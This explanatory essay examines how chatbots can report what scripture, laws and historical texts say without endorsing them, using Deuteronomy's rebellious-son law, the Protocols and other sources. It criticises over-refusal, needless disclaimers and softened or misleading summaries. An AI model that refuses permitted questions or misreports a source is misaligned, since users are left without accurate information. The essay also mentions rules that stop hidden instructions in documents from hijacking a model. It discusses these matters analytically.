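# Describing what a text says without endorsing it: how language models report scripture, law and historical sources

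## Reporting, asserting and endorsing

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude what books, laws and speeches say, and some of those texts contain claims or commands that most readers today find false or abhorrent. These chatbots run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Whether a chatbot describes a harsh text accurately is separate from whether it endorses the text's claims or only reports them. Philosophers of language developed most of the vocabulary for the difference between reporting and endorsing in their work on assertion and quotation, long before chatbots existed.

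Suppose a user asks what Deuteronomy, the fifth book of the Hebrew Bible, prescribes for a rebellious son. In the passage (21:18–21), the parents bring the son to the elders at the town gate and declare that he is stubborn and disobedient, a glutton and a drunkard. The men of the town then stone him to death.

A chatbot could report that Deuteronomy says the men of the town are to stone to death a son who will not obey his parents. It could refuse, saying that it does not discuss violence within families. It could soften the passage by saying that Deuteronomy tells parents to take a difficult son to the elders, who will hold him to account. Or it could speak as if the passage were right and say that such a son must die so that the evil leaves the community.

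Only the faithful report gives the user what they asked for. The user learns nothing from the refusal. The softened version is worse, because it leaves them with a false belief about Deuteronomy and no reason to check it. The version that presents the verse as right gives the correct penalty but doesn't make clear whose view this is.

### What a report commits its speaker to

A source text is the scripture, law, speech or document that the user asks about, and a report is a statement about what it says. A report is true exactly when the source text says what the report attributes to it. The truth of the reported claim makes no difference. "Ptolemy's *Almagest* says that the Earth stands still at the centre of the heavens" is a true report of a false claim. "Ptolemy's *Almagest* says that the Earth circles the Sun" is a false report, even though the Earth does circle the Sun. Likewise, "Deuteronomy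 commands the townsmen to stone a rebellious son" is a true report, however monstrous it would be to obey the command.

The reasoning goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who separated the content of a sentence from the force with which somebody utters it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example that if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street. A person who says this asserts the whole conditional without asserting that it is raining, and the conditional can be true on a dry day. "Deuteronomy says that" has a similar effect on the clause that follows it. The clause keeps its content, but the speaker asserts only the whole sentence.

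The speaker's own assertions still have to be true. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the intended character of its model, Claude. It defines a sincere assertion as a genuine, first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion, such as a persuasive essay requested by a user, is one that both sides know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. The constitution's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions.

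When a chatbot reports a harsh verse, it is making a sincere assertion about the source, not a performative one, even though it does not hold the view it reports. It asserts that "Deuteronomy says that p" without taking a position on p. A softened answer therefore fails this standard of honesty, however kind the motive, because it sincerely asserts something untrue about the book. The constitution also rules out false impressions created by selective emphasis or deceptive framing, which would seem to include an account that is accurate in every sentence but omits the stoning.

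Endorsement means presenting a source's claim or command as true, right or binding in one's own voice. The phrase "presenting as true" is imprecise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because guesses, conjectures and even an obsolete label on a bottle also present their contents as true in some sense. The definition therefore depends mainly on the words "in one's own voice". A common way to explain them is to treat assertion as a public commitment to the truth of a proposition, an account that *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) takes from linguistics. Someone who has made that commitment to the stoning law cannot say afterwards that they were only passing it on.

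Attribution is the wording that shows readers whose claim they are reading. It is usually a short phrase such as "according to Deuteronomy", but sometimes the context makes it unnecessary. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks what a tarot card means. Claude can simply explain the card because both understand that the answer belongs to the practice of tarot, and the user can still ask whether tarot predicts anything. Philosophers of law call this a detached statement, meaning one made from inside a system that the speaker need not accept.

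Some attributing phrases also endorse the claim they attribute. "Martha regrets drinking John's home brew" implies that Martha drank it, and so does "Martha doesn't regret drinking John's home brew". Linguists call an implication that survives negation in this way a presupposition. "Reveal" and "point out" likewise presuppose that the reported claim is true, so a chatbot that writes "the pamphlet points out that foreigners caused the famine" has endorsed the claim as well as attributed it. "Say" is safer. *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) gives the example "Mary said that John stopped smoking, but he never smoked", which is coherent because the assumption that John once smoked is attributed to Mary.

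The wording of an attribution seems to affect how readily a language model accepts a claim. Du and colleagues paired each of 3,462 facts with a conflicting falsehood, such as London being the capital of France, and worded each falsehood in 19 ways. They tested 18 models and counted a model as persuaded only if it denied the fact and affirmed the falsehood. Appeals to authority, such as "According to the World Factbook", were among the more persuasive wordings, while reports of somebody's belief, such as "My brother believes", were among the least persuasive. The experiment did not test how models report claims.

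### Accuracy and agreement

A report of a text is accurate if it matches the text, whether or not the speaker endorses what the text says. A speaker can therefore describe the passage about the rebellious son accurately or inaccurately, and agree or disagree with it in either case.

| | The account matches the source | The account does not match the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No endorsement** | "Deuteronomy says that the men of the town are to stone the son to death." | "Deuteronomy says that the elders are to rebuke the son and send him home." |
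| **Endorsement** | "Deuteronomy says that the men of the town are to stone the son to death, and that is what he deserves." | "Deuteronomy says that the elders are to rebuke the son and send him home, and parents today should follow its example." |

The top row includes reports that openly disagree with the text as well as reports that offer no judgment. "Deuteronomy says that the men of the town are to stone him, and this is cruel" is as accurate as the bare report. The example at the bottom right may be the hardest to notice, because it is pleasant to read. It praises a text for being mild when it is not, so neither a believer nor a critic learns from it what the law prescribes.

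Two of the opening answers fit the table badly. A refusal cannot be placed because it gives no account of the source. The answer that a disobedient son must die has the content of a bottom-left answer, but it does not attribute the claim to a source, so strictly it is not a report. A reader who did not know that the question was about Deuteronomy would take the answer for the chatbot's opinion.

### Use and mention

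Philosophers draw a related distinction between using a word and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) explains it with two sentences. A speaker who says "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while a speaker who says "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about the name itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to language models and counts attributed language, such as a quotation from a source, as one kind of mention.

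A chatbot can report what a source says in several ways. Direct quotation reproduces the source's words, as in "The King James translation of Deuteronomy reads 'stone him with stones'." Indirect quotation gives the content in the chatbot's own words, as in "Deuteronomy says that the townsmen must kill him by stoning." Mixed quotation combines the two, as in "Deuteronomy says that the townsmen must 'stone him with stones'," where the chatbot both uses and mentions the quoted words.

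The choice between direct and indirect quotation matters for accuracy, because quotation marks commit the writer to the exact words. "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but it becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor", although the two expressions mean the same. Indirect quotation allows such replacements, which makes it useful for explaining an old text but also allows a writer to soften it. "Kill by stoning" can become "punish severely", and the sentence still looks like a report. Speech usually has no counterpart to quotation marks, so a chatbot that reads its answers aloud has to put the attribution into words.

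The distinction between mentioning and using words does not always match the distinction between reporting and endorsing a claim. In "Deuteronomy says that the townsmen must kill him by stoning", the speaker uses "kill" and "stoning" with their ordinary meanings but endorses nothing. Gligorić and colleagues make the general point that neither using nor mentioning language necessarily commits the speaker to the truth of the source's statement.

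Slurs can hurt even inside quotation marks. Stojnić and Lepore demonstrate this with "mudblood", an invented slur that characters in the Harry Potter novels use for wizards born to non-wizard parents. The word still hurts in a denial ("Hermione is not a mudblood") and even in a sentence about its spelling ("'mudblood' has 8 letters"). It also hurts when a speaker reports what Draco, a bully in the novels, said about Hermione, even if the speaker adds that there is nothing despicable about such wizards. Ordinary words don't have this effect. Someone who says "Mary is not Italian" calls nobody Italian, and "'Italian' has 7 letters" is only about spelling.

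Stojnić and Lepore conclude that a slur's offensiveness cannot come from its meaning, because quotation normally suspends a word's meaning and quoted slurs still offend. They add that the offensiveness spreads to unrelated words that sound similar. In one case, an instructor explaining a common Mandarin filler word to a class said in advance what it meant, but still caused outrage because the word sounds like an English racial slur.

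Philosophers who locate the contempt in a slur's meaning can reply that quoted slurs generally offend less than slurs aimed at someone, as one would expect if quotation suspends that meaning. The remaining offence may come from the thoughts a word brings to mind, just as "'Hitler' is a German surname" makes people think of the man even though the remark is about a name. Cepollaro and Zeman (2020) record a similar split over indirect reports. Some theorists hold that anyone who reports a slurring remark always derogates the group too, while others allow that the contempt can sometimes belong to the original speaker alone.

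Both sides of this dispute accept that a quoted slur can hurt a reader, so when a chatbot transcribes a propagandist's leaflet, that hurt is poor evidence that the chatbot agrees with the slur. The chatbot may still have good reason to warn the reader, or to replace all but the first letter with dashes and say that it has done so. That reason would be the word's effect on the reader, which has no bearing on whether the report is accurate. Stojnić and Lepore reject blanket censorship of quoted slurs, though they preferred to use a fictional slur in their own examples.

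### Where a chatbot's report can go wrong

A chatbot consists of a model and several other components, and its report of a text can go wrong at more than one point. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. For a famous source, that collection includes the source itself, usually in several translations, along with sermons, commentaries, children's retellings and attacks. The model learns from all of these together, and the training goal does not specifically reward distinguishing Deuteronomy from writing about it. As a result, the model may get the wording wrong. It may also write as a believer would, since a sermon that opens with a verse usually goes on to agree with it.

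Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. Usually, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. Developers can also use written principles in this training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that Anthropic has its model criticise and revise its own answers against such principles. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses its constitution for Claude to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses.

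The model learns whatever habits the judges reward. If they favour answers that sound kind, a softened account of the rebellious son could score higher than a faithful one, particularly if no judge checks it against Deuteronomy. Softening could arise this way, but this doesn't show how often it does. Later training does appear to change how models treat claims in a prompt. Du and colleagues found that models with this extra training tended to go along with false statements in the prompt less than models with only the initial training. This helps a user who wants to know the capital of France, but a user who wants to know what a mistaken document says needs the model to set its own knowledge aside temporarily. The experiment did not test whether the same training makes that harder.

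Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its rules the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its models may not always follow them. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. A published rule in favour of faithful reporting is therefore evidence of what the developer wants, but only weak evidence of what the chatbot does. The rules also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* list another revision in October.

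Companies that build products on someone else's model can add their own instructions. Anthropic lets them confine Claude to certain tasks or have it decline certain questions, so if Claude refuses to discuss Deuteronomy in a homework app, it might be following the app maker's instructions.

Many products also run safety filters, which are classifiers separate from the model. A filter scores the user's message or the model's answer for harm and blocks whatever scores too high. OpenAI stresses that its Model Spec describes only the model, and that the whole product has further layers, including monitoring and policy enforcement. A filter can replace a faithful report with a refusal, but it does not rewrite answers, so a softened or endorsing answer has to come from the model and its instructions. If the filter mistakes mention for use, as Gligorić and colleagues found that several classifiers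 did in 2024, it may block a quotation of the stoning law as readily as a threat. The user usually cannot tell whether the model declined to answer or wrote an accurate report that the filter blocked.

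## Speaking from inside a law or a faith, and when to add a judgement

An accountant who tells a client, "You must file by the end of January," is describing the tax code, not judging whether the tax is fair. The client understands this even though the accountant doesn't mention the tax code and "must" sounds like endorsement. Chatbots often answer questions about laws and religions in the same way. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz explained how such statements work.

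### Hart and Raz on statements about rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart described two points of view a person can take towards a group's rules. People who accept the rules, and use them to guide their own conduct and criticise other people's, take the internal point of view. An observer who does not accept them takes the external point of view. In Hart's example, someone who watches a junction for long enough can predict that cars will stop when the traffic light turns red, much as they can predict rain from dark clouds. The drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and to blame anyone who doesn't.

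An outsider can also understand that the drivers are following a rule, and report this without accepting the rule. Hart thought the difference shows in how people talk. A person who accepts English law says "It is the law that ...", while an outsider says that in England they recognise as law whatever Parliament enacts. "The men of the town must stone him" is an internal statement about Deuteronomy's law, and "Deuteronomy says that the men of the town must stone him" is an external one.

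Raz used the term "detached statement" for a common way of speaking that fits neither description. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), he imagined an orthodox Jew who does not know his religion's law well and asks a Catholic friend, an expert in rabbinical law, what he should do. The friend replies that he should do such and such, though both men know that this is not what the Catholic thinks the Jew really ought to do. The Catholic is not speaking from the internal point of view, because he does not accept rabbinical law. Nor is he describing what Jews believe, since the problem may be so obscure that nobody holds a view on it. Hart later agreed with Raz that his own account had left something out.

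Raz also denied that the advice is a disguised conditional, "If you accept rabbinical law, then you should do this." The expert speaks as if the law were valid, and his friend understands that he is doing so. If the expert misreads the rule, his advice is wrong and misleads his friend about rabbinical law, even though he never claimed that the law binds anyone.

Raz's example works because the Jew knows which law his friend is speaking about and that his friend is a Catholic. A chatbot's user may know neither. Someone who asks "Can I charge my brother interest on a loan?" could be asking about Islamic law, the tax rules or ordinary decency. If the chatbot answers "No, interest is forbidden", the user cannot tell which system forbids it or whether the chatbot agrees. Opening with "In Islamic law" solves most of the problem, and the sentences after it can then be detached. A chatbot therefore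 needs to attribute its statements somewhat more often than the Catholic friend did.

### Describing a faith without judging it

Scholars of religion face the same difficulty, and many deal with it by bracketing, which means setting aside whether a religion is true while describing it. The term comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who put the existence of the outside world "in brackets" to study experience. Ninian Smart, who founded the religious studies department at Lancaster University, called his version methodological agnosticism. In *The Science of Religion and the Sociology of Knowledge* (1973), he argued that a scholar can describe the part God plays in believers' lives without deciding whether God exists.

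Bracketing does not require a scholar to accept the believers' explanation of everything. In *Religious Experience* (1985), Wayne Proudfoot gave the example of a man frightened by a log he mistook for a bear. It would be wrong to describe him as afraid of a log, because he was afraid of a bear, but it is reasonable to mention the log when explaining his fear. Proudfoot concluded that a description of a religious experience has to use terms the believer would recognise, while an explanation need not.

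Deuteronomy says the rebellious son is to be stoned so that the community will purge evil from its midst and all Israel will hear and be afraid. A chatbot could add that harsh family laws helped to protect property in a farming society, if historians support that. This explanation is in the chatbot's own voice, and it may be interesting. An answer that gives only the historical explanation leaves out the reason given in the text, so the user still doesn't know what the passage says.

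Some believers object to bracketing because they feel that treating revelation as one view among many already amounts to rejecting it. Some critics object that it shields religion from questions scholars would put to any other set of claims. Both have a point if nobody ever addresses whether the religion is true, but in a conversation the user can ask that at any time.

Believers sometimes state a doctrine without believing it. Tarnowski (2023), in *My religion preaches 'p', but I don't believe that p*, starts from the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true at once. Tarnowski imagines Cath, a devout Catholic who finds the Trinity incomprehensible. She is inclined to assert the doctrine and then add that she doesn't believe it. Bud, a Buddhist, says the same kind of thing about the teaching that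 birth is suffering. Tarnowski thinks both are sincere and rational, which is hard to explain if a religious assertion expresses faith and faith includes belief.

One possible solution is that religious assertions require less confidence than belief does. Cath might be confident enough to recite the doctrine but not to believe it. Tarnowski objects that this fails if Cath comes to believe that the doctrine is false. She would then need substantial confidence in the doctrine and even more in its denial, and the two cannot both be that probable. He prefers to give up the assumption that faith includes belief, and treats faith as an intention to form the beliefs that one's religion teaches.

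The sentence in Tarnowski's title is much less puzzling than Cath's, because it contains an attribution. "My religion teaches p, but I don't believe p" reports a doctrine and then a state of mind. This suggests a rough test for endorsement, which is to add a denial and see whether the result still makes sense. "Deuteronomy says that the town must stone him, but it must not" makes sense, but without "Deuteronomy says that" it is a contradiction unless the context supplies the attribution, as it does for Raz's expert.

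The test is not conclusive, because Cath can add "but I don't believe it" and still be speaking as a committed Catholic. Readers also need to know who is speaking and why. They know that Cath belongs to a church, but a chatbot that writes "The one God exists in three divine persons", with no framing in the conversation, gives them no reason to think it isn't making the claim itself.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

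As the tarot example shows, Anthropic's rules are close to Raz's account. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks for more care where an answer given from inside a practice could do harm, as with questions about alternative medicine. This care is mostly meant to prevent harm, since an accurate answer within a clear framework is already honest. A chatbot that explains what a homeopath would prescribe for a fever has not lied, but it may still need to tell a parent to call a doctor.

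The constitution contains few fixed rules on when to add such a remark. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and they ask Claude to consider users' immediate wants, goals and unstated standards, and to respect their right to make their own decisions. Someone who asks what penalty Deuteronomy prescribes first wants to know the penalty. They may also need a historical note, depending on whether they are writing a sermon, a history essay or a crossword.

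OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules and ranks them by authority. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the two that matter here: honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

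The more specific rules on describing texts go back to the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement, endorsed intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. The commentator Mowshowitz lists the rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. They include taking an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion, and complying with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content. The last rule lets the model translate or summarise a hateful leaflet that the user supplies. Users can change the default of objectivity only by asking explicitly, so that the model's stance doesn't, as OpenAI puts it, "quietly drift based on vibes". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the October 2026 version similar to its predecessor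 in philosophy and practice, which suggests that these rules still hold in substance.

OpenAI (2025) also gives quoted text no authority by default. The rule is meant to stop hidden instructions in web pages and documents from taking control of a model, but it resembles Hart's external point of view. If a user pastes in a chapter of Deuteronomy, the model should recognise its commands as commands and describe them, without treating them as instructions to itself.

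Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules lead to almost the same answer about the scriptural passage on the rebellious son. Anthropic's treatment of tarot extends naturally to scripture, and OpenAI's default is an objective account. Neither company requires the chatbot to condemn the passage. Both allow a user to request a sermon defending it, which would be a performance rather than a statement of the chatbot's own view.

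A law in force raises different problems. Section 295-C of Pakistan's Penal Code makes insulting the Prophet Muhammad punishable by death. If a user in Lahore asks whether they may post a particular joke, "You must not post that" is a useful detached statement, but the risk here is saying too little. Under Anthropic's approach to harm, Claude should state the penalty clearly and probably mention that mobs in Pakistan have killed people over accusations of blasphemy alone. Under the February 2025 rules that Mowshowitz lists, OpenAI's models should also give information without giving regulated advice, such as legal advice. A model following this rule would probably describe the section and suggest a lawyer before telling the user what to do. Neither company's rules require the chatbot to say whether a state should have such a law.

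Propaganda is the hardest of the three to describe from the inside. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery first published in Russia in 1903, purports to record a meeting at which Jewish leaders planned to take over the world. Islamic law and tarot have rules from which answers follow, and people who ask about them know they are asking about a practice. The *Protocols* consists of factual claims about real people, so if a chatbot wrote "The elders plan to control the press", readers would take it to be asserting a falsehood. The chatbot should attribute the claims to the text throughout.

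The model should also say that the document is a forgery. An account of Deuteronomy can be complete without a moral verdict, but an account of this document is incomplete if it leaves out the forgery, which is a fact about the source. A user who asks who attended the meeting is assuming that it took place. On any sensible reading of OpenAI's guidance on false premises, the model should explain that the meeting never happened.

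Models may not always follow these rules, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges this for Claude. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with its Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The tests covered the whole Model Spec, so they give no separate figure for how well models describe texts.

### Does describing a text without condemning it amount to approval?

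Many people feel that a chatbot should not recite a cruel law in a neutral tone without further comment.

1. The chatbot describes an abhorrent text and does not condemn it.
2. People who find something abhorrent normally say so when they describe it.
3. Listeners know this, so they take the chatbot's silence to mean that it does not find the text abhorrent.
4. A speaker who can foresee such an inference, and could easily prevent it, is responsible for it.
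5. The chatbot has therefore tacitly approved of the text.

The second step is the weakest. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the British philosopher of language Paul Grice explained how silence can convey a message. In his example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job, saying only that the student's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. Readers conclude that he is bad at philosophy, because the teacher must know how good he is and has left it out, though they obviously need to know. Grice called a message of this kind a conversational implicature.

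The letter carries an implicature because it leaves out what its readers asked for. If somebody asks which penalty Deuteronomy prescribes, "death by stoning" answers the question completely, so they have no reason to look for a hidden message. The same answer to "What do you make of this law?" would be evasive, and the person asking could fairly wonder why.

The argument also applies when the chatbot brings up the text unprompted. Suppose a parent asks how to handle a teenager who keeps missing school, and the chatbot replies that Deuteronomy tells parents to take a disobedient son to the elders for stoning. Under Grice's principles, the parent should assume that the reply is relevant, and it is relevant only as a suggestion, even though the chatbot attributes it to Deuteronomy. A chatbot that volunteers a harsh text when asked for advice has to explain why it is citing the text.

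The user's purpose also matters. A translator, a law student and a woman whose former husband keeps quoting the verse at her might all ask about Deuteronomy, and none of them is likely to mistake an accurate answer for approval. People read encyclopedia articles about massacres without assuming that the writers approve of them. The user's purpose is often less clear to a chatbot than it would be to a friend, but most people who ask what a text says probably want to know what it says.

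The third step has some experimental support. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris had American students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even students who were told that the writer had been assigned a side judged the writers of pro-Castro essays to be more favourable to Castro than the writers of anti-Castro ones. People evidently read attitudes into words even when they know of another explanation. However, the essays argued for a position, while a chatbot's report attributes one to someone else. That difference may weaken the effect, but the experiment did not test it.

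Even if users infer that the chatbot isn't appalled, they may not think it approves. They may assume that it has no opinion or is keeping its opinion to itself, as librarians usually do. The argument's conclusion depends on users inferring approval, which the earlier steps don't establish.

A user who is unsure can also ask the chatbot, which a reader cannot do with a book. Anthropic relies on this in the tarot example. The safeguard is lost when the answer leaves the conversation. If a teacher pastes it into a handout, for example, the pupils cannot question the chatbot. This is a good reason to put the attribution in the text itself, so that it is copied too, but a much weaker reason to add a condemnation, since the teacher can judge what the class needs.

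### The case against automatic disclaimers

There are several problems with adding a disclaimer every time, though a developer who accepts all this might still prefer to do so because it adds only one sentence.

An added judgement can be insulting. A person who asks about the stoning of a son very likely knows that stoning is cruel, and telling them so suggests that they might not. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults, and they count needless caveats and unrequested moralising as faults. OpenAI takes a similar view in its example of a request for a tobacco company's business plan, where the bad answer begins with ethical questions the user should consider first and the good answer starts on the plan. When OpenAI updated one of its ChatGPT models in March 2026, it listed fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements, because such caveats interrupt the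 conversation.

A stock disclaimer would probably do little for readers who sympathise with the text, though supporters of disclaimers may have them in mind. Someone who half believes the *Protocols* has already heard people call the book hateful, but may not know that in 1921 *The Times* showed that its author had copied large parts of it from a French satire that had nothing to do with Jews. A good answer would include that information anyway.

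Uneven warnings are a bigger problem. If a chatbot adds a warning to harsh verses in the Quran and none to comparable verses in Deuteronomy, readers will see a judgement about the two religions, whether or not the developer intended one. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues attached warnings to some false news headlines and found that readers became more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning. The same reasoning could apply to chatbots and scripture, though the study did not test either. Once users expect a disclaimer on every text that the chatbot disapproves of, a missing disclaimer looks like approval. Adding disclaimers would then make the second step of the tacit-approval argument true, when it was false before.

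If a developer tried to avoid this by attaching a disclaimer to everything objectionable, someone would have to decide what counts as objectionable. Most ancient law codes contain punishments that shock modern readers, and many laws in force today shock people in other countries. Any list of objectionable material would reflect the views of whoever drew it up and would never be complete.

Disclaimers can also replace the answer. A model might answer the question about the rebellious son with, "Deuteronomy contains laws that reflect the norms of an ancient society, and many people today find them troubling. It is important to read them in their historical context." Every word is defensible, but the reply leaves out the penalty, which was death. The omission is easy to miss because the reply sounds responsible.

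Anthropic also worries about how fixed rules of this kind generalise. If Claude were taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, Askell and colleagues think it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to, and behave accordingly elsewhere. An automatic disclaimer looks like the same type of rule, though this is Anthropic's present understanding of how training generalises and has not been shown for disclaimers in particular.

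Additions are still worthwhile when they tell users something they need and probably don't know. A user may act differently on an answer after learning that a document is forged, that a court has struck down a statute, or that a remedy is dangerous. A sentence that only expresses the chatbot's disapproval usually doesn't affect what the user does, unless they asked for it.

### Hard cases

The case for adding a judgement is clearest when somebody is about to act on the text. Suppose a father writes that his son has stolen from him again and asks what the Bible tells him to do. Raz's expert answered in detached terms because his friend wanted guidance, and a detached "you should" works as guidance. It would be dangerous here because the father could take it the same way. The chatbot should attribute the law to Deuteronomy and tell the father plainly, in its own voice, not to hurt his son.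 It should also find out whether anyone is in danger. Mowshowitz's list of rules for OpenAI's models includes one on trying to prevent imminent real-world harm.

Most risks are smaller and fall mainly on the user. In the Gospel of Mark, Jesus tells a rich man to sell what he has and give to the poor. A reader might ask about the verse because they are thinking of doing the same. The October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, tells the model to raise consequences that a person may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as their decision. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. For the reader of Mark, the chatbot could report the verse without softening it, mention that Christians have disagreed about whether it applies to everyone, ask how they would pay the rent, and leave the decision to them.

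Children need a different answer, but it should still be true. If an eight-year-old asks what happened to naughty sons in the Bible, a chatbot can say that one old law said a son who kept disobeying his parents could be put to death, and suggest talking to a parent or teacher about it. It can leave out how stoning kills, but it should not say that the elders only scolded him. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, which include being respectful and transparent and encouraging them to involve a trusted adult when there are signs of real risk. A fifteen-year-old with a homework question about Deuteronomy shows no such sign and should get a straight answer.

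A believer who asks as a believer is in the same position as the Jew in Raz's example. If a Muslim asks what breaks the fast during Ramadan, "Eating or drinking deliberately breaks it" is a better reply than one that inserts "Muslims believe" into every sentence. The added phrase would be accurate, but it would keep reminding the user that the chatbot is an outsider. The chatbot also shouldn't assume that the user believes everything, as Tarnowski's Cath and Bud show.

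A believer may also be asking about something other than the wording of a text. An Orthodox Jew who asks what the law requires of the parents of a rebellious son wants to know the rabbinical law. The rabbis attached so many conditions to the passage that, according to one opinion in the Talmud, no such case ever happened or ever will. "You should take him to the elders" would be a poor detached statement, because it follows from the verse alone and not from the law the user lives by.

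When a user asks directly whether a text is right, the earlier defence of silence no longer applies, because another description would, like Grice's reference letter, leave out the judgement they wanted. The request doesn't settle what the chatbot should say, though. Anthropic wants Claude to keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself by default, as professionals who deal with the public tend to do. OpenAI's default is objectivity, which generally means setting out the main views on a moral question without choosing one. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI made an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, which the model should call wrong.

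Stoning a son for disobedience surely falls under the exception, so a chatbot asked whether Deuteronomy is right about this can say no without changing its account of what Deuteronomy says. Informed people disagree, however, about whether God exists in three persons, so the chatbot can explain the main positions and decline to pick one. If it declines, it should say so, because a vague answer invites the user to guess.

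In the last case, which only looks like a request for a report, a user asks the chatbot to "summarise" a manual for making a nerve agent. Reporting the instructions without endorsing them does not make them safer to share. A reader can follow "The manual says to heat the mixture to this temperature" just as easily as "Heat the mixture to this temperature", because attribution changes only who is making the claim.

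OpenAI's rule on transforming content is based on the assumption that a user who supplies restricted material already has it, so a translation or summary adds little. That assumption fails if the user supplies only a manual's title and the model has to produce the method from its training, or if the user pastes in a garbled recipe and the "summary" corrects the mistakes. The rule therefore covers only transformations that add no new harmful detail, and it never covers prohibited content. OpenAI also sets limits that nobody can override, including on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and these take precedence over the rule. A chatbot can still tell the user who wrote the manual, when it appeared and what its author hoped to achieve, and it can say that it has left out the method.

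## What counts as an accurate account of a scripture, a law or a historical source

A chatbot can only report a text faithfully if the meaning of "What does it say?" is clear. The question can be about the text's wording, its plain sense, how a community interprets it, or what force it has now. These four answers all differ for the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which introduced Prohibition.

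The Eighteenth Amendment's wording prohibits "the manufacture, sale, or transportation of intoxicating liquors". Its plain sense, meaning what a competent reader of the time would have understood, is that people could no longer make, sell or move alcoholic drinks, though they could still drink them. Congress interpreted "intoxicating" to cover anything with at least half a per cent of alcohol, including the weak beer that some supporters had expected to keep, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1920. The Amendment now has no force, because the Twenty-first Amendment repealed it in 1933.

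A true answer to one question about what a text says can be a false answer to another. "The Constitution bans the sale of beer" is a fair account of how the courts read the Eighteenth Amendment in 1920, but someone about to open a bar needs to know that it is false today. Users rarely specify which question they are asking, so a chatbot has to make clear which one it is answering.

### Deuteronomy on the rebellious son

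In Deuteronomy 21:18–21, the parents have already disciplined their son without success, and they accuse him together. The men of the town then stone him, and the passage includes no defence by the son and no verdict by the elders. The standard English translations differ in wording ("stubborn", "wayward", "defiant"), but they agree on this plain sense.

The rabbis' conditions appear in the Talmud, a collection of Jewish law and debate from late antiquity. On page 71a of the section Sanhedrin, Rabbi Judah points to the parents' complaint that their son will not obey "our voice". Because "voice" is singular, he infers that the law applies only if the mother and father have the same voice, and then that they must also match in appearance and height. Hardly any couple could meet these conditions. Rabbi Simeon asks whether parents would really have a son stoned for eating some meat and drinking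 some Italian wine. The Talmud links both rabbis to the opinion that no such case ever happened, and explains that the law exists so that people can study it and be rewarded. Rabbi Jonathan disagrees, saying that he saw such a son and sat on his grave.

A faithful account could read: "Deuteronomy commands the men of a town to stone to death a son whose parents accuse him of stubbornness, disobedience, gluttony and drunkenness. The rabbis of the Talmud restricted the law so heavily that some said it had never applied to anyone, though one rabbi disagreed. No court enforces it today."

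A misleading account might say, "The law of the rebellious son was symbolic, and nobody ever carried it out." This presents an interpretation as the plain sense of the text, and one side of a rabbinic dispute as historical fact. The rabbis were writing many centuries after the law and were arguing about what it required, so their dispute is poor evidence of what ancient Israelites did.

The opposite error is to infer a community's beliefs from the plain sense of its text, as in "Judaism tells parents to have disobedient sons stoned." That claim is false, but a reader who checked it against Deuteronomy would think it correct.

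### The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850

The US Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act to help slaveholders recover people who had escaped to other states. Its wording is less blunt than its usual name, because it refers to a "person held to service or labor". A slaveholder or his agent could bring a captured person before a federal commissioner, who decided the case without a jury and could not admit the captive's testimony. The slaveholder's side paid the commissioner ten dollars if he issued a certificate for the captive's removal and five dollars if he found the evidence insufficient.

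Suppose a chatbot writes, "Commissioners received between five and ten dollars for each case." Both figures are right, but the sentence leaves out that the fee depended on the outcome. A reader would probably assume that harder cases paid more, and would miss the reason the fees became notorious.

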